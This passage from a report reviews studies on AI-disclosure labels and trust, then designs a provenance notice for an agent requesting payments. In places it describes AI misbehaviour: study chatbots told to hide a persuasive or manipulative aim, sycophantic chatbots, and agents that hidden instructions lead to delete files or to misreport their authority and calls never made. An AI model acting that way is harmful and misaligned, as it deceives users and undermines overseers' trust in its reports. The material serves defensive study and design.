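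Other studies did find an effect. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, cites work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments partly made up for this. It also cites an experiment by Ballot and colleagues with 554 people, in which talking to a language model weakened belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and weakened it more when people thought they were talking to a human. In both cases the AI was correcting false beliefs, so knowing about the AI left people worse informed.

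### A chatbot that discloses its aim

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a notice modelled on Article 50 in the last week of July 2026, just before the rule took effect. Each of 1,500 UK adults gave an opinion on one of 60 policies before and after talking with a chatbot for two to six rounds. The survey introduced the conversation as outreach from a campaign for the policy. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence, without revealing that persuasion was its goal.

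The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice varied:

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- |
| No notice | 12.6 |
| A card before the chat and a banner during it, both stating that the chatbot is an AI | 13.1 |
| The same, plus the position it would argue for, its instructions, and the fact that it had to hide its goal | 6.3 |

An ordinary significance test can't show that the AI notice is ineffective, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to treat any effect smaller than 3.7 points as practically equivalent to none. They then tested separately whether the notice reduced or increased persuasion by at least that much, and rejected both possibilities. They estimated the effect at 0.06 points, with a 90%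 confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside the 3.7-point margin. An effect of a point or two in either direction is still possible. Gallegos and colleagues report no such test, but their 95% confidence interval for the AI label against no label, −1.73 to 1.96, would also fit inside this margin.

The most likely reason for the null result is that people already knew they were talking with an AI. In every group, including the one without a notice, 98–99% said they had talked with an AI chatbot. Among people shown no notice, 29.5% remembered seeing one. People did not overlook the real notice, since 97.8% of those who saw it recalled it correctly.

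The fuller notice gave people information they lacked, and it roughly halved the shift. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies. People who saw this notice argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about 5 points colder out of 100, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They also considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI notice alone, which didn't disclose the campaign's intent, caused no such backlash.

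It is unclear which part of the fuller notice reduced the chatbot's influence. The admission that the chatbot had to hide its goal may have had the most effect, and an honest agent would have no such admission to make. People whose views shifted less did not necessarily judge better, because the chatbot was instructed to rely on evidence and some of its arguments may have been worth accepting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that public bodies could use such chatbots to inform people, and that they would lose some influence too.

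The experiment also required everyone to chat for at least two rounds, so it couldn't measure whether a notice makes people walk away. That may be a label's largest effect on what people do. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) reports that in an older sales experiment by Luo and colleagues, disclosing that the seller was an AI reduced purchases by more than 79%. Customers can end a sales pitch whenever they like, while paid participants have to finish the survey. The bookkeeper is also less free to walk away, because an email about an unpaid invoice is harder to ignore than a sales pitch.

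### Exposing an aim the sender hides

A fraudster won't disclose an agent's aim, so someone else would have to expose it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built an interface to do this and tested it on 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot secretly pursued a harmful aim, such as nudging people towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money.

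Half the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, small tags marked replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve.

| Outcome | Ordinary chat | With disclosures |
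| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift towards the chatbot's aim (0–100 scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (1–7 scale) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rise in confidence in one's own belief (0–100 scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |

People's intention to act on the advice also fell, but by less than their trust in the chatbot's intentions (0.52 versus 0.84 standard deviations). Even when the tags were visible, 40.5% of people's messages contained no resistance, and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives.

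The interface worked only because it could display the tactic and aim that the chatbot had to choose before each reply. An attacker outside a laboratory won't supply that information. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of the researchers agreed only moderately on a set of 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them at all.

As in *Are You Sure?*, every participant faced an attack, so nobody knows whether people would also turn against a good adviser if the interface wrongly flagged its replies.

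### Lower trust, similar influence

A warning can lower people's opinion of an AI without much reducing its influence on them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Everyone except a comparison group saw a banner above the chat throughout.

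The table shows each banner's effect, in standard deviations, compared with no banner. An effective warning would lower the values in the second and third columns and raise those in the last.

| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief that one was in the right | Intention to repair the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "This chatbot is AI, not human." | No significant change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
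| It is AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Both explicit warnings also made the chatbot seem less objective and people less inclined to use it again, but only the two effects on trust were statistically significant. The plain AI notice changed nothing the researchers measured.

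Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the warnings changed people's view of the chatbot but not its influence on them. Their data don't fully establish that the influence was unchanged. They had decided in advance that an effect below 0.15 was too small to matter, but for people's belief that they were in the right, the 95% intervals for both explicit warnings extend to about 0.2 in the helpful direction. The warnings could have weakened that belief about as much as they weakened trust. The evidence that the warnings had little effect is firmer for people's intention to repair the conflict, which the strongest warning increased by 0.09 at most.

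Still, both experiments told people something unflattering about the chatbot, so the contrast with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result needs explaining. One difference is that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice named the exact position the chatbot would argue for, while Ibrahim and colleagues' banner said only that it "may" agree too readily. People often accept that a bias affects others but not themselves, so a general warning is easy to dismiss. People also want to hear that they were right in a quarrel, and they have less at stake in an unfamiliar policy. The warnings didn't make people feel any less understood or validated, and flattery may work through those feelings. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

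For Dana, the more specific notice might read "the requested payment would go to an account that Northmill has never used". A notice such as "AI can make mistakes" is closer to the banner that people disregard.

### Images and headlines that could be real

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr stress that their result doesn't apply to social media feeds, where people may not know who or what made a post. Labels can have a larger effect there. For *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw a post with a misleading AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already flagged.

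In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label describing the image as both AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34. But labels that mentioned only AI had almost no effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. People may share an image because it is funny even if they doubt it, so weaker belief doesn't necessarily change behaviour.

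The drop in belief was welcome because all the claims were misleading. But readers seem to treat "AI-generated" as a hint that content is false, and to do so just as strongly when it is true. Altay and Gilardi found in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* that people doubted labelled headlines even when they were true or written by a human. Readers assumed that an AI had produced the whole story by itself.

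Missing labels can also mislead. Altay and Gilardi cite earlier research in which marking some false news as false made unmarked false stories more believable. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Labels on AI images reduced belief in the claims shown with them, whether false or true, and made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. A fraudster's unlabelled email to the bookkeeper could gain credibility in the same way.

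The average effect of a label is a poor measure of its value. Gallegos and colleagues used only corrected messages, Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading images, and Smith and colleagues used only a manipulative chatbot, so none of the three studies could measure both over-reliance and under-reliance.

### What disclosure costs honest senders

An AI label can reduce trust in the sender even when the message remains just as convincing. The best-known evidence comes from 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona, with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025) reports three of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers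 who disclosed it 20% less.

Trust fell even when the sender said that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had reviewed the AI's output. According to the abstract of *The transparency dilemma*, the paper on these experiments, this happened whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

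In a follow-up paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to three doubts that disclosure raises. Readers wonder whether this is a normal way to do the job, whether the person is making an effort, and whether the result reflects that person's own judgement. These doubts are about people who hand over work that others expected them to do themselves. In notes on the original paper, Glessmer (2025) quotes its finding that readers trust a person who discloses AI use even less than an autonomous AI agent doing the same task. "An AI agent acting for Northmill wrote this message" might therefore reduce trust in Northmill less than "Dana wrote this message with the help of AI".

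The kind of message matters too. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, had 399 people in two studies read a message from a fictional friend, with or without a line saying that AI had helped to write parts of it. In the second study, 280 of them rated the friend's warmth from 1 to 7:

| Message | No label | AI label |
| --- | --- | --- |
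| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made people who sent thanks or apologies seem less warm, but it didn't make people who boasted or blamed seem colder. Khadpe and colleagues attribute this to AI-assisted messages being weaker evidence of what their senders are like, whether the message reflects well or badly on them. A request to confirm an account number reveals little about anyone's character, so Northmill has less warmth to lose than someone who sends an AI-written apology. The label did lower the sender's average competence rating across all four kinds of message, from 4.70 to 4.09, and competence matters in a payables department.

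AI labels don't always carry a penalty. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) notes that disclosure had both positive and negative effects in advertising, and that the disclosure studies it reviews all used American, Dutch or British participants. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people judged comments for faulty reasoning and rated their trust in the commenter. Trust was highest for comments labelled as human (3.69) and about equally low for those labelled as AI (2.93) and those with no label (2.83). Comments with either of two labels that combined a human and an AI were in between (3.39 and 3.06).

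Of the labels tested in these experiments, those combined labels are the closest to a review state such as "Read by a person". Mentioning a human seems to raise trust above the level for AI alone, which is helpful if somebody checked the message and harmful if nobody did. Schilke and Reimann's participants gave less credit for human review, perhaps because the comparison was with a sender who hadn't mentioned AI.

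### The incentive to stay silent

Senders notice these downsides. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) said, "I don't tend to tell people I use AI for my emails". Another would be ashamed to admit using AI tools at all. Some would tell colleagues but not clients.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when a third party exposes the AI use. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025), they conclude that openness may be the better policy in the end. Whether it is depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose disclosure lowers a client's trust in the sender by 16%, as it did for the professor, and exposure lowers it by twice as much (an invented figure). Staying silent then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. Since people are poor at recognising AI text, the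 chance for a single email is probably far lower.

A voluntary label therefore penalises the senders who use it, and Schilke and Reimann warn that this can encourage them to hide their use of AI. A mandatory label removes the choice for companies that obey the law, but needs enforcement to affect the rest. Schilke and Reimann suggest using AI detectors to enforce it, which Glessmer considers questionable.

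People who don't use AI have a problem too, because they can't easily prove it. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) argues that an unverifiable claim of not using AI can sound like a suspicious denial. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), the trust penalty for AI writing arises where readers believe that some content comes from AI and some doesn't, so they can suspect any of it. A business inbox in 2026 is such a place. If Dana writes to the bookkeeper herself and adds "no AI was used", the line might do her more harm than good.

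### Credit for detailed disclosure

LeeYouk's *Unspectacular Feed*, from November 2026, is a prototype social media feed that tries to make disclosure rewarding. People who post an image state which AI technique they used and why. They can also attach the original picture and the prompts, and mark the altered areas. An automatic detector looks for undeclared AI use, and each profile shows how often its owner has disclosed AI use.

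In a test with posts about a conflict between the United States and Iran, 15 viewers made 135 assessments. In 26 of them, the viewer was comfortable with the disclosure but had little trust in the image. For one declared AI image of a world leader, comfort with the disclosure averaged 3.53 out of 5, while trust in the image averaged only 1.73. These viewers were reasoning well, because openness about how a picture was made is a good reason to think better of the person who made it, but can also be a reason not to treat the picture as evidence. The bookkeeper could also appreciate Northmill's openness and still phone before confirming the account.

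Fourteen of the 15 viewers said that a profile's disclosure history influenced their trust in its posts. A sender might therefore offset the penalty by building trust through reliable disclosure over time. However, the study had no comparison group, and it recorded viewers' impressions, not whether they judged images more accurately.

The 15 creators who filled in the forms made mistakes that would mislead a careful reader. One selected "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images. For an image that came with neither an original picture nor a chat link, nine creators attached pictures and three gave links, all of which belonged to other tasks. Most of the creators were experienced AI users and had the facts available. A detailed label is only as accurate as the process that fills it in, which is a reason to have Northmill's systems supply an agent's details automatically. The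 detector was a poor backup, since in a separate check it caught only 35% of images that AI had partly edited.

### Address, role and status remain untested

No published experiment appears to have shown human readers an agent's address, role or status and measured how they responded. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately left out the author's identity and affiliation, and the other experiments used labels about AI involvement, intent or likely faults. The nearest test, *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026), studied AI systems that coordinate other agents. It found that vouching for the agents' identities made a risky label more credible to the coordinating systems.

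The existing results don't settle the matter by analogy. An AI notice fails with Dana because it tells her nothing new, but she may well not know that the payables agent can't approve payments or that Northmill suspended it this morning. These facts resemble the disclosed instructions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment because they can give the reader new information. Unlike those instructions, they contain no accusation against the sender, and the accusation may be what put people on their guard.

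The most relevant evidence comes from studies of how news readers respond when told where content came from. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which readers trusted articles less when they were labelled as AI-generated, even though they rated them as accurate and fair. Trust fell less when the article also listed its sources. LeeYouk cites another news experiment in which detailed disclosures lowered trust and subscriptions but led more readers to check the sources. A publisher might count that as a failure, but at Northmill, a finance manager who trusted the message a little less and looked up where the account number came from would stop the payment.

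## Showing the source when the reader has to decide

Dana's screen reads "Northmill Payables: 18,400 euros. Approve or reject?" A more useful notice would show her, before she clicks, who sent the request, whether the agent is allowed to make it and where the new bank details came from. There is no direct test on people, so the closest evidence comes from an experiment with AI readers and from web browsers, which have displayed security symbols since the 1990s.

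### The notice, line by line

| Line | What Dana would see | Who writes it, and from what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Address and operator | payables@northmill.example, run by Northmill Ltd. Signature valid. | The approval system, from the agent's key |
| Authority | May prepare this payment if you confirm it. May not approve or release it. | The approval system, from the signed grant |
| Status | Active, checked at 10:02 | The approval system, from the status service |
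| Review state | No person has reviewed this request. | The approval system, from its own log |
| Bank details | From an email received on 3 December. Not in the supplier file. No confirmation on record. | The approval system, from the mail system and the supplier file |
| Agent's explanation | "Payment ready for approval. Bank details are up to date." | The payables agent |

Only the line about the bank details gives Dana a reason to stop, so it belongs at the top of the screen, next to the supplier's phone number from Northmill's own file.

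The agent may write only its explanation. The approval system must write everything else, and the agent must be unable to change it, because a misled agent can describe itself and its work falsely. For example, a hijacked agent could claim that it is authorized to approve payments, or a revoked agent could claim to be active. If a hidden instruction in the invoice led the agents to report a phone call that never happened, Dana would see that report on the same screen as "No confirmation on record", and the contradiction would be a strong warning.

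Software can track where the account number came from, so the agents don't have to. The mail system can tag every value that the reading agent extracts from an email, and Northmill's software can copy the tag each time one agent passes the value to another. An agent might still lose the tag by retyping the number in ordinary text, so the approval system also compares the account number on the finished payment with the supplier file. If it finds no match and no tag, it shows "Origin unknown", which should worry Dana at least as much as "From an email". The line changes to "Confirmed by telephone" only when a signed-in employee records the call and the number they dialled.

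The agent's text also needs its own box, in plain type, without colours or symbols. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could convincingly imitate the official lines inside its explanation.

This arrangement fails if an attacker gains control of the approval system, or if a careless colleague records a call that never took place. It is also harder to provide for the supplier's bookkeeper, whose software can check Northmill's domain, and perhaps a signed grant, but not Northmill's approval log. Her screen should therefore present the review state as Northmill's claim.

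### What authentication is worth

A valid signature is useful, but it can do harm if Dana treats it as a reason to skip other checks. In an invented example, 9,800 of 10,000 payment requests are legitimate, 150 are impersonations, and 50 come from Northmill's genuine agent after someone has misled it. Authentication lets through 1% of the impersonations and 99% of the genuine agent's requests. A phone call to the supplier catches 90% of both kinds of bad request.

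| | Requests | Pass authentication | Also survive a phone call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impersonations | 150 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Genuine but misled agent | 50 | 49.5 | 4.95 |
| All bad requests | 200 | 51 | 5.1 |

Authentication removes about three-quarters of the bad requests, but 97% of those that remain (49.5 of 51) come from the genuine agent and carry its valid signature.

| Dana's checks | Bad requests that get through |
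| --- | --- |
| None | 200 |
| Phone call only | 20 |
| Authentication only | 51 |
| Both | 5.1 |

If Northmill adds authentication and Dana keeps calling, the number of bad requests that get through falls from 20 to 5.1. If she stops calling because she sees "Signature valid", the number rises to 51, so adding authentication has made Northmill less safe. If she calls about only some of the requests that pass authentication, chosen at random, Northmill does no worse than before as long as she checks at least 68% of them.

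She is understandably tempted to stop calling. Before authentication, one request in 50 was fraudulent, and she caught a fraud about every 56 calls. Now only one in 191 is fraudulent, and she has to make about 212 calls to catch one. At 20 euros of staff time per call, the cost of catching each fraud has risen from about 1,100 euros to about 4,250. The calls are still well worth the money if a typical loss is 18,400 euros, but they won't feel worthwhile after 150 suppliers have confirmed that everything is fine.

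The result depends on the mix of attacks. If the misled agent sent only 10 of the 200 bad requests, authentication alone would let through about 12, fewer than the phone call alone. The two methods would break even if the misled agent sent about 18. A company that mostly faces crude impersonation could gain from authentication even if its staff became lazier. But attackers who find impersonation blocked have a reason to try misleading the genuine agent instead.

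### How AI readers treat a vouched-for identity

TrustFork, the September 2026 benchmark in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, measures whether an AI system decides whom to trust based on identity labels or evidence. Its 1,890 tasks are built from 30 risky situations, such as a web page with a hidden instruction to delete a file. In each task, a coordinating agent directs four sub-agents. It can't change files itself, so it has to choose whose advice to follow and which sub-agent may act. One sub-agent has private instructions that make it risky, while the other three work for the user. The researchers can change a sub-agent's label without changing the model behind it.

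They tested 16 systems, which combined eight AI models with three programs for running agents (OpenCode, OpenClaw and Pi). When another sub-agent's evidence contradicted the risky advice, the coordinating agents still acted on that advice in 72.0% of cases on average (range 48.0% to 100%).

The average gives each system equal weight, and rates such as 66.7% and 100% suggest that some systems met this situation only a few times. Overall, the paper lists only 760 runs out of 27,826 in which a sub-agent kept its authority after evidence had contradicted it. Bad decisions also did not always cause damage. Kimi-K2.6 acted on the risky advice in every contradicted case but had one of the lowest scores for final harm.

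The labels seemed to have a large effect. The coordinating agent obtained the risky advice in 25.9% of tasks when labels correctly showed which sub-agents belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The labels may not account for the whole difference, because the mix of models behind them also changes in the paper's examples.

The timing of the correction also mattered. When all four sub-agents replied and a correction arrived before the first action, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks, compared with 56.5% when the correction came after the first action. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained 96.1% of the time. A bank transfer is similarly hard to reverse, so Dana needs to know where the account number came from before the payment goes out.

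#### Three defences

The researchers tested three defences, all with the same coordinating model, Minimax-M3:

- **Anonymity:** software replaces the sub-agents' names with letters and removes model and company names from their replies.
- **Attestation:** software compares each sub-agent's provider and model with a trusted list, publishes the result and rejects any mismatch.
- **Checking first:** software blocks each change until the sub-agent has looked at fresh evidence.

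The table shows the harm at the end of the task, from 0 to 100:

| Program | No defence | Anonymity | Attestation | Checking first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Harm was higher with attestation under all three programs, although the change under OpenClaw is negligible and the results table gives no margins of error. According to the researchers, attestation leaves the label in place and makes it more credible. It proves only which company's model is running. The risky sub-agent really was that model, but its private instructions, which no attestation covered, made it dangerous. Northmill has the same problem when its genuine agent signs a request based on a fraudster's email.

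*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* favours anonymity, which improved 20 of the 24 scores (eight measures under three programs). But final harm, arguably the most important measure, got slightly worse under two of the three programs. Attestation had mixed results, improving 11 of the 24 scores. These results are a poor argument for hiding the sender from Dana, who needs to know whom to ask when something looks wrong.

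Checking first made little difference to final harm and more than doubled the time per task under OpenCode, from 153 to 341 seconds. A check can fail if it relies on the same bad evidence as the original decision. In one run without this defence, the coordinating agent asked a second sub-agent to verify the first one's work. The second sub-agent opened the same web page, read the same hidden instruction and carried out the same deletion. Dana would make a similar mistake if she confirmed the new account by calling the phone number in the fraudster's email.

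#### Would people react the same way?

The general mechanism could well apply to people, though the size of the effect may differ. A true statement about identity can increase trust in something it doesn't cover, and workers in the interviews on manager-like agents expected a familiar name to make an agent seem more credible. But TrustFork's labels mostly concerned AI brands and model families, and in mixed groups the coordinating agents gave sub-agents from their own family about 20 percentage points more work than an even split would. Dana has no model family to favour, can phone someone outside the system, and may have to explain a loss to her employer. TrustFork also used another AI for the scoring, though it agreed reasonably well with human experts on a sample of 96 runs.

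The biggest difference may be that a person can overlook a label, whereas an AI processes it as part of its input. Attestation might therefore mislead Dana less than it misled the coordinating agents, but it might also help her less.

### What happened to identity symbols in web browsers

The nearest precedent for a line naming an agent's operator comes from web browsers, which for years showed a company's legal name beside the web address if the company had bought an Extended Validation certificate. The issuer of an ordinary certificate checks only that the applicant controls the domain, but for an extended one it also checks the company's legal identity, which takes days or weeks.

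Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, measured what people did when the name was hidden. For two weeks in January 2019, Google's Chrome browser hid it from 1% of users and kept showing it to another 1%, with millions of browsers in each group.

| On sites with a verified company name | Name shown | Name hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forms submitted, per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
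| Suggested card details accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Page visits that ended with a closed tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Panel with site details opened, per page visit | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The name attracted clicks, but people who opened the panel seldom used anything in it. The researchers suspect that these people clicked by accident or out of curiosity.

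All the websites were genuine, so the users were right to carry on. The experiment still imitates one kind of attack, in which a fraudster copies a site perfectly but can't obtain a certificate in the company's name. Users would avoid that attack only if they noticed that something was missing, and their behaviour gives little sign that they did. A green "verified" mark beside Northmill's agent would have the same weakness, since it would protect the bookkeeper only if she noticed that a fraudster's email lacked it.

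Making the web address more prominent didn't help much either. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google sign-in page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com, in one of seven designs, six of which emphasised the real domain in different ways. Across all designs, 85% of participants identified the site as Google and 13% identified it by its address. No design made a significant difference to how comfortable people felt about logging in, and one participant felt very comfortable "because the URL looks like a Google page should".

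People who felt comfortable mostly cited the page itself, saying it looked familiar or came from a company they trusted. But a fraudster controls everything on the page. On Dana's screen, the agent's explanation plays the same role as the page, and an attacker can influence it. An older study that Thompson and colleagues cite found that a verified company name didn't help people detect a fake browser window drawn inside a web page, even after instruction. The study had only 27 participants, but it is a good reason to keep the agent's text in a plain box.

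Verified names can mislead even readers who notice them. One researcher obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified", and another registered a company named "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments company of that name. If an agent's message showed its operator's legal name, the operator could use the same tricks.

People did notice the padlock, but they misunderstood it. It means that nobody can read or alter the data travelling between the browser and the site. According to Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* (2023), only 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood this, and nearly all phishing sites display the padlock too. Google announced a trial of a more neutral symbol in Chrome 93, and people in the trial opened the site's controls more often. The company then scheduled a neutral settings symbol to replace the padlock from September 2023.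 Readers could misread "Signature valid" in the same way, so plainer wording would be safer, such as "Sent by Northmill's agent. This does not confirm the bank details."

#### From badges to questions

Chrome now relies less on badges and more on interrupting the user. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026), in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, announced in October that the browser asks all users by default before opening an unencrypted connection. The old "Not Secure" badge fell short, they write, because people may overlook it, it never appears during a brief redirect from one site to another, and it appears only after the data is already at risk.

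Asking users before every unencrypted connection would have been too disruptive when such connections were common. In 2015, only 30–45% of page visits in Chrome were encrypted, but by about 2020 the share had reached 95–99%. The remaining unencrypted visits were still numerous enough to annoy people, so the engineers exempted private sites, such as those on a company's internal network, and stopped asking again about insecure sites that someone visits regularly. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three.

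This approach solves an easier problem than Dana's. A browser can detect with certainty whether a connection is encrypted, but not whether the person at the other end is honest, and an encrypted phishing site doesn't trigger the question. The bookkeeper's mail program couldn't yet use this approach for agents, because few organisations give their agents separate identities and a warning about every unidentified agent would appear constantly. Northmill has more control over its own approval system and can require every agent there to identify itself.

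### Constant, on request or only when it matters

Northmill could show the source notice all the time, show it when Dana asks for it, or interrupt her when a payment is risky.

With constant display, nobody needs to predict which fact will matter. Dana can spot something odd that no rule covers, such as an email that arrived at three in the morning. She also doesn't have to click anything, and the information reaches people who don't know it exists. But the browser experiments suggest that she will stop noticing lines that hardly ever change. For example, if the approval system already refuses requests from suspended or revoked agents, the word "active" will appear on every request she sees and won't help her decide. Constant display is more useful to the bookkeeper, whose software can't yet refuse such requests.

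Showing the source on request keeps the screen clear and leaves room for detail, including the original email, each agent's step and the full grant. Jang and Sundar favour letting users choose which explanations they see and when, partly because too much explanation can overwhelm people and a badly designed one can increase over-trust. They cite research in which people felt more in control when they could adjust the tone and length of an AI's answers, though that is very different from inspecting a bank account's history. The weakness of this option is that only someone who is already suspicious will look. Even when the company name was displayed, only 4.65% of Chrome users opened the details panel during the two-week experiment.

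The strongest evidence supports interrupting the user. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers do this when a site's identity looks suspicious, for example because its domain resembles a popular one. They note that designers have got people to heed full-page security warnings more often, but redesigned badges haven't helped people detect attacks. *Are You Sure?* also recommends interruptions that take little effort to check, together with "actionable provenance", meaning evidence of origin that the user can act on. The supplier's number on file is an example of such evidence.

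The rule for when to interrupt the reader should depend on facts that software can establish without the agent. It could use whether the account is in the supplier file, but not whether the agent thinks the payment is unusual. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 invented requests involve a new account, including all 200 bad ones. After authentication, 249 of those 400 would remain. Dana would make 249 calls instead of 9,753, still stop all but about five of the bad requests, and uncover a fraud in almost one call in five. Real fraud is presumably much rarer, so a smaller share of her calls would uncover it, but she would still make far fewer calls.

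The rule will miss fraud it doesn't describe, such as an inflated invoice from a supplier whose account is already on file. Dana might also come to treat every request without an interruption as safe. A short source line should therefore remain visible on routine payments.

Northmill could limit repeated questions, as Chrome does by exempting sites that a person visits regularly. But an exemption for a regular supplier would also help a fraudster who writes in that supplier's name. Once Dana has confirmed an account, the exemption should therefore cover only that account number.

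Some decisions shouldn't reach Dana. If a request has an invalid signature, software should reject it without asking her, because asking would take up her attention and risk her accepting it by mistake.

| Situation | What the approval system does |
| --- | --- |
| Known account, active agent, permitted action | Shows a short source line, with details on request |
| Account not in the supplier file | Stops the payment, shows where the number came from and the supplier's number on file, and asks Dana to record a call |
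| No recent answer about the agent's status | Holds the request until it has one |
| Failed authentication, revoked agent or forbidden action | Refuses the request and informs whoever manages the agent |

Dana could choose how much detail to see on routine payments, as Jang and Sundar suggest. She shouldn't be able to switch off the stop for new accounts, because she would be most tempted to switch it off on the last day of the month, when forty payments are waiting.
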